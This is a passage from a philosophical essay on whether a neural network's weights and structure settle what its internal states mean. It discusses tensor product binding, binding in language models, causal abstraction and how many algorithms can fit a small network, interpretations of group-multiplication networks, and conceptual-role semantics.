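Raw distances between states can't matter either. In the original network, the states for x = 1 and x = 2 are (0, 2) and (2, 3), about 2.2 apart. In the rescaled version they are about 4.1 apart, while the distance between the states for x = 0 and x = 1 is 1 in both. A theory that takes content from positions in activation space has to correct for rescaling or explain why one scale is the right one.

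The same problem affects an earlier proposal by Shea. According to Townsend, Shea's vehicles are clusters of nearby activation patterns, meant to abstract away from individual weight matrices so that different networks trained on the same task can share them. But if we stretch one axis far enough, the patterns in a cluster can end up far apart. Stretching is less of a problem for Azhar's regions, because their boundaries stretch with the space and the same inputs stay on the same side.

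In all three versions, the unit that computes max(0, 2x − 2), or twice that, contributes 8 to the output at x = 2 and is off for the same inputs. We could reasonably treat the versions as one network described in different ways, just as a set of accounts is the same in euros or in cents and with its entries in any order.

But the function alone is a very coarse criterion. Replacing unit 1 of the original with two copies of itself, each with an outgoing weight of 2, would never change the output. So if only the function matters, nothing inside the network matters, including the number of hidden units, and it is hard to see how an internal state could have a content of its own. A defender of form will probably say that content depends on how the network computes its function. That raises the question of whether the weights settle which algorithm the network is running. But she can still ignore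 order and scale, since the three versions go through the same steps.

The original and rescaled networks would, however, learn differently from the same example. In ordinary training, the size of the next change to an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activation, which at x = 2 is 2 in the original and 4 in the rescaled version. Someone who thinks that content depends on how a system would learn could therefore count scale as a real difference.

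### The demand for constituents

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that an internal state that expresses a whole thought needs more than a position in activation space. They accepted that both networks and symbolic systems have states that represent things, but objected that a network's states are related to each other only causally, whereas symbols can also be parts of other symbols.

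They argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is what we would expect if both thoughts are made of the same parts in different arrangements. But if a network has a separate unit for each thought, it could easily have had one without the other. Similarly, people who can infer "A" from "A and B" can do it whatever A and B are, which makes sense if the process responds to the structure of the representation.

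Fodor and Pylyshyn required constituents to be present whenever the whole is. For example, the word "John" is on the page every time someone writes "John loves Mary". *Connectionist Languages of Thought* describes such constituents as literal parts of a sentence, in space if it is written and in time if it is spoken.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that implement a symbolic system, but thought the details of such networks would be irrelevant to psychology. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations in networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

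Directions have this problem when we combine them by adding. The vectors for "duck" and "capybara" have the same sum in either order, so, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, a duck sitting on a capybara would have the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called tensor product binding. It uses one vector for each thing (the filler) and one for each role, and binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved be (1, −1). Each product has four numbers, so we need four units. We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

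| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves Mary** (sum) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** (sum) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences now have different representations. To find the lover in the first one, we take half the sum of units 1 and 2, and half the sum of units 3 and 4. This gives (1, 2), which is John. If we subtract instead of adding, we get (3, 1), which is Mary. Units 1 and 3 hold 4 and 3 in both sentences, which is John plus Mary. Units 2 and 4 hold the information about who loves whom.

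Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that, on this scheme, the constituent "John" is not present in the representation of "John loves Mary". None of the four units stores John's values, 1 and 2, and we have to calculate them. They argued that a constituent that isn't present can't cause anything, so it can't explain why thought is systematic.

But suppose we use (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the roles. The activations for "John loves Mary" become 1, 3, 2 and 1. Units 1 and 3 hold John's numbers, units 2 and 4 hold Mary's, and both are literally present. This representation differs from the first only in its axes and scale. If the vehicles are directions, John is as much a part of the first representation as of this one, and the objection works only if we insist that vehicles are single units or groups of units. There is some reason to insist on this, because ReLUs act on units one at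 a time, so the axes can affect what happens next. But Fodor and McLaughlin would need a separate argument for this claim about vehicles.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a more general distinction between concatenative and functional compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as a sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable ways of building the whole from its parts and getting the parts back. For example, if John is the number 2 and Mary is 5, we can encode "John loves Mary" as 2² × 3⁵, which is 972, and "Mary loves John" as 2⁵ × 3², which is 288. The numeral "972" doesn't contain a 5, but we can recover the 5 that stands for Mary by factorising 972.

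Van Gelder's distinction seems right, so we should look for parts that the network's own later processing depends on. It isn't enough that a researcher can recover the parts, since the structure might come from her analysis rather than from the network.

### Binding in language models

Tensor products get large quickly, since a filler of 5,000 numbers and a role of 10 need 50,000 units. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a more compact method, in which the network multiplies the first item x by a fixed matrix A and the second item y by another matrix B, then adds the results to get r = Ax + By. This keeps the order of the items and needs no extra units, though it makes them harder to read back accurately. They point out that the result resembles the output of attention, the operation by which a language model copies information from earlier words to later ones.

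If networks do this, a sparse autoencoder would find one direction for a duck in the first position and a different one for a duck in the second, without any sign that the two are related. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. They leave open whether, and how far, real networks behave this way.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found early evidence of how language models bind people to their attributes. Given a text that assigns different attributes to different people, the models they studied attached a shared "binding ID" vector to each person and the matching attribute. Intervening on these vectors changed which attribute the model gave to whom. As Wattenberg and Viégas note, such a vector may have no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs or outputs, and a researcher who expects every direction to stand for something in the world could miss it.

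These early experiments used only two or three pairs at a time. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They wanted to know what a model uses to retrieve the right item, and they designed pairs of texts so that three possible answers would come apart:

1. The original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. It asks what Tim loves, and the answer is tea.
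2. The second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. It asks what Ann loves, and the answer is pie.
3. The researchers take the activations at the last word of the second text and put them into the model while it processes the original one.
4. If those activations carry a position ("the second pair"), the model will now answer jam. If they carry the name Ann, it will answer ale. If they carry a direct pointer to pie, it will answer pie.

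The language models used all three mechanisms. In lists of twenty groups, with three items per group instead of two, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of a small Gemma model's behaviour. There the model relied more on the name and the pointer, and many of its other answers came from groups near the right position. A model combining all three mechanisms agreed with the language models' next-word predictions about 95 per cent of the time.

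This is good evidence that the network uses something like constituents. When the researchers changed the binding information, the answer changed as they had predicted, so the network itself uses this information. The mechanisms also work for arbitrary names and foods. The network applies a common procedure to whatever fills the role, which is what Shea means by computation that is not specific to a content. But a classical symbol system would find the tenth group as easily as the first. In these models, position is represented less precisely in the middle of a list, and two other mechanisms compensate. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have to decide how reliable a structure must be to count as one.

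### Tests of Fodor's criteria

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of Fodor's later requirements for concepts into four tests, which they ran on five image networks. For the tests, they made pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge, so "dax" might mean fuzzy ovals in a ring.

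- Does the network apply the name when, and only when, the picture has the right properties?
- Does the same probe detect "oval" in every class of ovals, including classes it wasn't trained on?
- If they remove "oval" from the activations, do "fuzzy" and "ring" stay intact?
- Does removing "oval" damage the network's use of the names that depend on it?

The networks generally did well on the first three tests but did not meet the criterion for the fourth, which matters most for whether the parts have effects. Lovering and Pavlick treat that question as open, because their removal method erases only information that lies along directions, and they applied just one round of it in most experiments. Williams and colleagues report another objection, that the method can't distinguish the property researchers meant to remove from others that correlate with it.

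The tests also leave out the case that started the debate, the difference between John loving Mary and Mary loving John. They use combinations like a fuzzy oval, which is the same thing as an oval that is fuzzy, so a plain sum of directions could represent it.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that networks still lack systematic compositional abilities. They re-examined a network by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who claimed in 2023 that a special kind of training gives networks human-like systematicity. The network receives a few examples of an invented language, in which words stand for colours or for operations such as repeating a colour, and must then translate new phrases.

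Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, with only the words and colours changed. When they ran every test phrase ten times, the network was right only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time on the three worst episodes. In one of these, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice". In another episode, it grouped the words of a phrase differently depending on the colours, although a process that responds to structure should group them the same way whatever the colours are.

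These failures show that the training doesn't reliably produce systematic behaviour, which was Lake and Baroni's claim. They are weaker evidence for the conclusion about neural networks in general, since they come from one fairly small network and the percentages are from its worst episodes. Mistakes also don't prove that constituents are missing. People misread complicated sentences too, and Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't conclude from this that people have no language of thought.

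### What the parts mean

Suppose researchers eventually find a network whose states have constituents that fully meet Fodor's requirements. They could then explain how the network gets from the contents of the constituents to the content of the whole, but they would still not know why the constituents have the contents they do.

The tensor product shows this. We said that (1, 2) was John and (3, 1) was Mary, but we could have said they were Oslo and Rome, with the roles "the more northerly city" and "the more southerly city". The four activations 4, −2, 3 and 1 would then mean that Oslo is north of Rome. The arithmetic for building the representation and taking it apart would be the same.

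According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, someone who believes in the language of thought can combine it with a theory that explains meaning by relations among representations or by causes in the world.

Structure greatly reduces how much a theory of meaning has to explain. A network that can put any of 1,000 names into either of two roles can represent a million states of affairs for a single verb. If it had a separate, unstructured state for each, we would need a million explanations of why those states mean what they do. If its states are built from constituents, we need one explanation for each of the 1,000 names, one for each role and one for the verb. We also can't read (1, 2) as John in the lover role and as Oslo in the loved role, unless we give up the claim that it is the same constituent in both.

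## Do the weights settle which algorithm a network runs?

Someone who thinks that form fixes content could say that a state gets its content from the algorithm it is part of. This helps only if a network's weights settle which algorithm it runs, and the threshold unit from the hallway gives us reason to doubt that they do. Like any AND gate, it computes OR if we count "low" as true instead of "high".

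| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high = true | If low = true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

On the first reading, the unit checks whether the door and the window are both open, and on the second, whether at least one is shut.

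### Do we need content to identify a computation?

The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a device with three voltages that we can read as either an AND gate or an OR gate without swapping true and false. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. On both readings, high is 1 and low is 0. The device is an AND gate if we count medium as 0, and an OR gate if we count medium as 1.

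Shagrir concludes that a system's physical organisation can support several computations at once, and that we may need the contents of its states to say which one it performs. If he is right, the defender of form has a problem, because she wants to derive content from the computation but needs that content to identify the computation.

Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher of computation, thinks we can identify computations without assigning content to their states. On his account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its states by a rule that depends only on differences between those states. We can say that the threshold unit's output is in state X if both inputs are in state X, and in state Y otherwise. This description fits both the AND and OR readings, and it predicts everything the unit does.

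We can look at what the output of Shagrir's device is connected to. If it drives a bell that rings only at high voltage, medium and low voltages have the same effect on the bell, so we can tell that the device works as an AND gate in this system without knowing what the bell means.

Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that a physical system's dynamics often leave open which function it computes. They also suggest that a single brain structure may serve several cognitive functions through different computations.

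Piccinini's side seems to have the stronger case about algorithms. Once the sensors are in place, the two readings of the threshold unit don't conflict, since on both a high output corresponds to an open door and an open window. In a neural network, the later layers play the same role as the bell, and their weights are part of the syntactic description. But the neutral description doesn't help determine what state X means, because it is the same in the hallway and in the clinic.

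### A rock with a clock and a dial

A more radical worry is that almost anything runs almost any algorithm. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a device with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second. If we call its first four states s1, s2, s3 and s4, and let "A" stand for s1 or s3 and "B" for s2 or s4, then the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just like the automaton. Searle's example of a wall that runs a word processor relies on the same kind of trick.

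In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers began with Block's reply to Searle that the object must also behave correctly in states and with inputs that never occurred.

He then showed that this requirement is too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial with many settings. Every combination of a time and a setting is a different physical state, so we can assign a different run of the automaton to each setting. The mapping then gives the right result for every state the automaton could have started in, even though the rock only keeps time.

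Chalmers's solution was to consider automata whose states have parts. An object implements such an automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the object, and the regions depend on one another in the way the program specifies. A clock and a dial don't have enough causal structure for this.

A neural network easily meets Chalmers's standard for implementing the most detailed description of itself, in which each neuron is a part and the weights specify how it depends on the others. So the weights settle one algorithm, the network's arithmetic. Difficulties arise when researchers look for a simpler algorithm that the arithmetic carries out.

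### Counting the algorithms in a small network

Causal abstraction is the leading account of when a simpler description of a network is correct. It maps parts of the network to an algorithm's variables and requires interventions on each part to have effects that match those of interventions on the corresponding variable.

For example, suppose an alarm should sound if exactly one of the door and the window is open, a function called XOR. One algorithm works out whether either is open and whether both are, and sounds the alarm if the first is true and the second false. To test whether a network runs this algorithm, researchers can proceed as follows:

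1. They open the door and the window and record the neurons that supposedly carry "both".
2. They shut the window and run the network again, but force those neurons to keep their recorded values.
3. In the algorithm, "either" and "both" would now be true, so the alarm should stay silent. They check whether it does.

The proportion of such tests that a network passes is its interchange intervention accuracy.

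Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this pick out a single explanation. They trained a network on XOR that was small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that still give the right outputs when everything else is deleted. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

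Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of gate readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such fit, and none had exactly one gate reading. The counts fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to four. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had the same problem, with 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

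A single neuron can be several gates for the same reason Shagrir's device can. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 if the door and window are shut, 0.5 if one of them is open and 1 if both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.25 as true, and AND if we count only those above 0.75 as true. Méloux and colleagues left out readings that merely swap true and false. In one circuit with four hidden neurons, allowing such swaps at those neurons would raise the number of readings from 24 to 384.

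These numbers overstate the indeterminacy. The neuron with three levels registers how many of the two are open, and reading it as either an AND gate or an OR gate omits some of that information.

Some of the other differences concern cases that never occur. The 24 readings of that circuit use only six sets of cut-offs, with four readings for each set. Two of the readings, for instance, have the same cut-offs, but a neuron in the second layer is an OR gate in one and copies its first input in the other. Their outputs would differ only if the first layer indicated that the door and window were both open and also both shut. No input produces this combination, but we could set the first two neurons to those values and see what the third one does. The weights determine the result, so Chalmers's requirement about what would happen in other states rules out at least one of the two readings.

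The number of circuits is also weak evidence of how many algorithms the network runs, because a part that would work by itself may not be what produces the output when the rest of the network is present. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires an account of all the network's states and a causal justification for leaving any out. The usual tests don't require this. Applying the full requirement would probably rule out many of the competing explanations, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

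### When the mapping does the work

In those experiments, each variable had to correspond to whole neurons. This is close to Chalmers's demand for separate regions, but it is too strict for networks that spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore often transform a layer's activations first and look for the algorithm's variables in the result. If the transformation is a rotation, they are in effect looking for directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if we allow any transformation that can be undone. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five conditions:

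- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from the network's own runs, as in the alarm test. It implies that if a network gets the right answers, every algorithm that gets the same answers fits it equally well. Because of the theorem's last condition, this doesn't mean that a chess program is also sorting names.

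As a simplified example, suppose a network for the XOR alarm has a single hidden number, h, and its later layers sound the alarm if h is between 0.5 and 2.5. Here are two ways to translate h into the variables of an algorithm.

| h | When it occurs | Alarm | "Either open", "both open" | "Only door open", "only window open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both shut | off | no, no | no, no |
| 1 | only door open | on | yes, no | yes, no |
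| 2 | only window open | on | yes, no | no, yes |
| 3 | both open | off | yes, yes | no, no |
| 4 | never | off | no, yes | not used |
| 1.5 | never | on | not used | yes, yes |

The second algorithm sounds the alarm if either of its variables is "yes". Both are never "yes" at once in normal operation, so when we intervene to make them so, we are free to choose h. We choose 1.5, which turns the alarm on, as the algorithm requires. For the first algorithm, the impossible combination is "both" without "either". The alarm should then be off, so we choose 4. The network now passes every test for both algorithms.

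The proof does something similar for networks in general. No two inputs produce the same pattern of activations, so the transformation can identify the input from its pattern and compute the value each variable should have. Every answer also has a pattern that leads to it, so the transformation can turn each edited set of variables into a pattern that gives the required answer. A layer that preserves the whole input is rather like the dial in Chalmers's rock, because it gives the mapping a separate state for every case.

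Sutter and colleagues then tried this on language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 and 410 million parameters. The task was to predict the next name in a text. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next name should be Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a sufficiently flexible transformation, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random. For the largest model, the fit was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to succeed at the task around step 3,000.

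Models with random weights aren't running an algorithm for finding who receives a mango. The transformation has learned the task, and it produces names through the models. This case goes beyond the theorem because these models don't solve the task.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable transformation exists, and training may not find it. In another experiment, small networks were given two pairs of inputs and had to answer yes if the inputs matched within both pairs or within neither. A flexible transformation fitted a sensible algorithm to trained networks almost perfectly in every layer, and to networks with random weights with over 80 per cent accuracy. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, accuracy never got much above 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the transformation was too small.

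### Two accounts of one network

Researchers can also disagree about a network without using exotic mappings. Networks trained on mathematical groups are a well-documented case. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five people in five seats. The network receives the index numbers of two rearrangements and must output the index number of the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other.

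Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks with one hidden layer solve this by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. They call such an assignment a representation, which has nothing to do with content. The algorithm has three steps:

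1. Look up the matrices for the two rearrangements.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each of the 120 possible answers, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The right answer gets the highest total.

The network they studied most closely used two of these assignments. One gives each rearrangement a single number, which is 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other gives each rearrangement a four-by-four matrix. With these matrices, the total in step 3 is one less than the number of seats a possible answer gets right, so it is 4 for the right answer and 1 for an answer that is right about only two seats.

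The evidence looked strong. The two totals explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores the network gave to possible answers. Nearly all the variation in the numbers it looked up for its inputs fitted the two kinds of matrix. Of the network's 128 hidden neurons, 119 belonged to the larger matrices, 7 belonged to the single numbers, and 2 were never active. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the product of the larger matrices from the hidden layer, the network's error rose from almost zero to worse than guessing, while deleting what their account treats as noise did no harm. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, although networks with different random starting weights often used different matrices.

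Step 2 was the weak point. In the neurons for the larger matrices, the product accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variation, and another 12.1 per cent was unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how the neurons could multiply single numbers, but had no comparable derivation for whole matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that, before the ReLU, each input's contribution to a neuron took only a few values, depending on which coset the rearrangement belonged to. A coset is a certain kind of subset of the group, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the person in seat 5 to seat 2.

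Their example of such a neuron responds to whether the combined rearrangement moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1. The first rearrangement contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if it moves this person to seat 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 respectively. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if the person it puts in seat 1 comes from seat 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 respectively. If the first rearrangement moves the person from seat 5 to seat 2 and the second moves whoever is in seat 2 to seat 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0 and the neuron is off. If the second instead leaves the person in seat 1 where they are, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2 and the neuron is on.

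The neuron is also off when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron, with the signs reversed, to detect those cases. Both neurons are off only if the person goes from seat 5 to seat 1. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing seats, the network can identify the right answer without multiplying matrices.

So much evidence fit the first account because the two accounts can predict the same scores, even though they describe different ways of computing them. Suppose the coset neurons were perfect switches, which are off only for moves that the combined rearrangement really makes. Each possible answer consists of five moves, one for each seat, so the number of its moves whose switches are off is the number of seats on which the answer is right. That number is the total from the matrix account plus 1. Tests of the scores alone therefore can't decide between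 the accounts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, revised the explanation again. They use what they call a ρ-set, a finite collection of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For the larger matrices in our example, the ρ-set can have one vector for each seat. Multiplying the vector for seat 5 by the matrix of a rearrangement then gives the vector for the seat where the person in seat 5 lands. A neuron that uses these vectors can therefore both depend on the matrices and be constant on each coset.

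They also turned their account into compact proofs, which show that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy without running it on every pair of inputs. This is a demanding test of the account, because a proof based on an explanation that misses something important will guarantee only a low accuracy.

Stander and colleagues took their disagreement with the earlier work to show how hard it is to be confident about an interpretation, even for small networks and well-understood mathematics. That seems right, but it concerns what researchers can find out. Later researchers made progress by examining the neurons in more detail, and what they found was already in the weights. The explanations based on matrices and cosets also conflict less than they first seemed to. The case therefore gives little support to the view that there is no fact about which algorithm a network runs.

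### Which mappings should count?

The obvious reply to the theorem is to restrict the transformations. With rotations only, the fit for the mango task improved as the largest Pythia model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for the view that networks represent things as directions, but admit they can't justify this formally. Even a rotation sometimes did better than the model itself, so the rotation may also have learned a little of the task.

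One reasonable argument for preferring simple transformations is that a layer begins with weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can immediately use information that lies along a direction. If a transformation needs eight layers to extract a variable, the rest of the network may not be able to extract it at all. But this doesn't justify allowing only directions, because the puzzle network in the previous section encodes one feature by distance, and its later layers can extract it. A better rule might be that a mapping should do no more computation than the network's remaining layers could do, though that would still leave some choice about where to set the limit.

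Another reply is to demand that a mapping work for new cases. The flexible transformations did work for new texts with familiar names, which is why they looked convincing, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't in the training set. A mapping that has to be trained on each name separately doesn't capture a general variable for the order of names. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also connect the question of which computation a system implements with generalisation and prediction. On this approach, the mapping is part of the explanation, and we judge it by what it lets us predict. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* likewise calls for researchers to state the assumptions under which a mapping is valid.

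Requiring a mapping to generalise rules out those that merely memorise, but more than one may remain. Williams and colleagues think we shouldn't expect a single correct mapping, because a mechanism can have several correct descriptions at different levels. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a basic event or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell, and neither description is the only correct one. Similarly, they don't think sparse autoencoders have necessarily failed if they divide a network into finer or coarser features. The best division depends on our purpose, such as controlling the outputs or detecting deception.

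This is convincing for descriptions at different levels, since they can all be true. It doesn't help with algorithms that compete at the same level, and Méloux and colleagues looked for such algorithms. They compare them to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two algorithms predict the same result for every intervention we could make on a network, including ones that produce states it never reaches by itself, it is hard to see what further fact could make only one of them correct. But competing algorithms for small networks often predict different results for some intervention that nobody has tried.

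Even so, some indeterminacy about which algorithm a network runs will probably remain, and it matters more for content than for engineering. An engineer who wants to predict a network's behavior can use whichever algorithm is convenient. But if a state's content depends on the algorithm, and the choice of algorithm depends on what researchers want to explain, two researchers with different aims could assign the state different contents and both be right. The defender of form could accept this for derived content, which people can reassign, but not for original content.

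Even if the weights settled which algorithm a network runs, they would not settle what its internal states mean, because the same trained network can be used for different subjects. The network trained on the 120 rearrangements of five seats receives only index numbers. The 120 symmetries of a four-dimensional figure with five corners combine according to the same table, so a mathematician could use the same weights to study that figure.

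## Can relations among a network's states give them meaning?

A defender of form could reply that the rearrangement network is too simple to be a fair test. Its states concern only five seats, or five corners, so nothing in it favours one subject over the other. A language model has many interrelated states, connected with seats, theatres, tickets, corners and geometry. Perhaps so many relations leave each state only one possible meaning.

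### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that even a very rich system of symbols isn't enough to give the symbols meaning. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters. He follows the book's rules for which characters to copy out in return, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what any of them mean. A computer running a program for Chinese has nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

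Rapaport (2002), in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, grants that a computer has only symbols and relations among them, but thinks these are enough for understanding. A symbol's meaning is usually thought to lie in its relation to something that isn't a symbol, and Rapaport locates that something inside the system too. For example, a child who learns the word "dog" forms one internal state for the word and another for what dogs look like. Because both states are internal, the link between them is as syntactic as the relation between two words.

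Rapaport adds that we often understand one thing by comparing it with another that we already understand, and that this must end with something we understand without comparing it to anything else. In his view, we understand that thing by being practised at handling its symbols, as all of us are with the language we think in.

Rapaport's model thinker is a program called Cassie, whose mind is a network of labelled nodes. One node stands for roundness. When Cassie learns that round things have curved surfaces, this node gains new links and, on his view, meaning. A fax machine understands nothing of the text it transmits, because the text isn't linked to anything else in the machine. If the machine connected the text to a large store of knowledge, it might begin to understand it. Rapaport says the same would apply to a neural network, which is just as syntactic as Cassie.

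Rapaport concedes that if Cassie calls a plate round, she has no access to the relation between her word and the plate. Another thinker can say what her word refers to, but only by relating his representation of the word to his representation of the plate. Rapaport concludes that we need the outside point of view to check whether Cassie's thoughts match the world, but not to explain how she understands.

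This is a plausible account of how Cassie's understanding grows, but the child's internal picture can't determine what "dog" means until something determines what the picture represents. Suppose the locksmith in the hallway adds a second unit, fed by a camera that faces the door, and wires it to the first. Suppose the nurse in the clinic does the same, but with a thermometer instead of a camera. The two units are linked in the same way in both buildings.

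Rapaport also quotes the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum on CYC, an enormous database of common knowledge. They say we could rename all its terms G001, G002 and so on, and then work out the original names "using our knowledge of the world". That may well be true, but it supports claim (c), that an informed investigator can recover content from form, and the investigator's knowledge isn't in the database.

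### Conceptual roles

Rapaport's view is a version of conceptual-role semantics, on which a state's meaning is its role among the system's other states. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this theory to models trained only on text. Their example is the concept of a postage stamp. Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but we can imagine stamps that are made of glass, larger than a house, or made by ants out of scent. All count as stamps because you pay for them and attach them to a letter to have it delivered. So the concept depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

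Piantadosi and Hill are replying to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus can use the word "coconut" correctly in a message, but it couldn't pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Piantadosi and Hill object that this argument assumes meaning depends on reference, even though many meaningful expressions, such as "aphid-sized accordion" or "king of San Francisco", refer to nothing. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

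Piantadosi and Hill's examples support their view less than they seem to. There are no aphid-sized accordions, but aphids and accordions exist, and we understand the phrase because we understand its parts. A defender of reference needs only the parts to refer. Their other examples, "justice" and "wit", are harder for that defender to explain. Piantadosi and Hill are probably right that conceptual role matters a great deal for such words, but this doesn't show that it is enough to give "coconut" its meaning.

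Proponents of this theory have a better argument, based on what text contains. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, people's concepts produced the text on which language models train, so a model might recover relations among those concepts from the text. If it has learned that people affix stamps to letters so that someone will deliver them, it has part of the role of "stamp". On this theory, we have to examine how a model's internal states are related to tell what it means, because we can't tell from its architecture or training data.

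Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations among pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. In his classification, Searle as well as Bender and Koller deny that language models have either. Rapaport, like Piantadosi and Hill, grants them only the inferential kind. Other writers think that language models also refer to things, either because their internal structure resembles the world's or because they are linked to the people who wrote their training text. Still others think that only chatbots that have learned from human feedback can refer. Søgaard accepts both structural resemblance and links to people as sources of reference.

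He suspects that Searle's side and Rapaport's largely agree about the facts. Both could accept that a model moves correctly from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle", and disagree only about whether to call this syntax or semantics. If so, the remaining dispute is whether relations among states can also make one of those states about cars.

### Positions in a space

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics applies conceptual role to activation space, so that a state's content depends on where it lies relative to the other states. His standard example is a space of faces, in which each face has its own region and similar faces are close together. He draws the space with three dimensions but thinks the human one probably has at least twenty.

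Some evidence suggests that networks arrange their states this way. NETtalk, a 1980s network, learned to pronounce English text. When its makers, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, grouped its internal states by distance, the states for hard "c" were next to those for "k", and the states for vowels were separate from those for consonants. The view also helps explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

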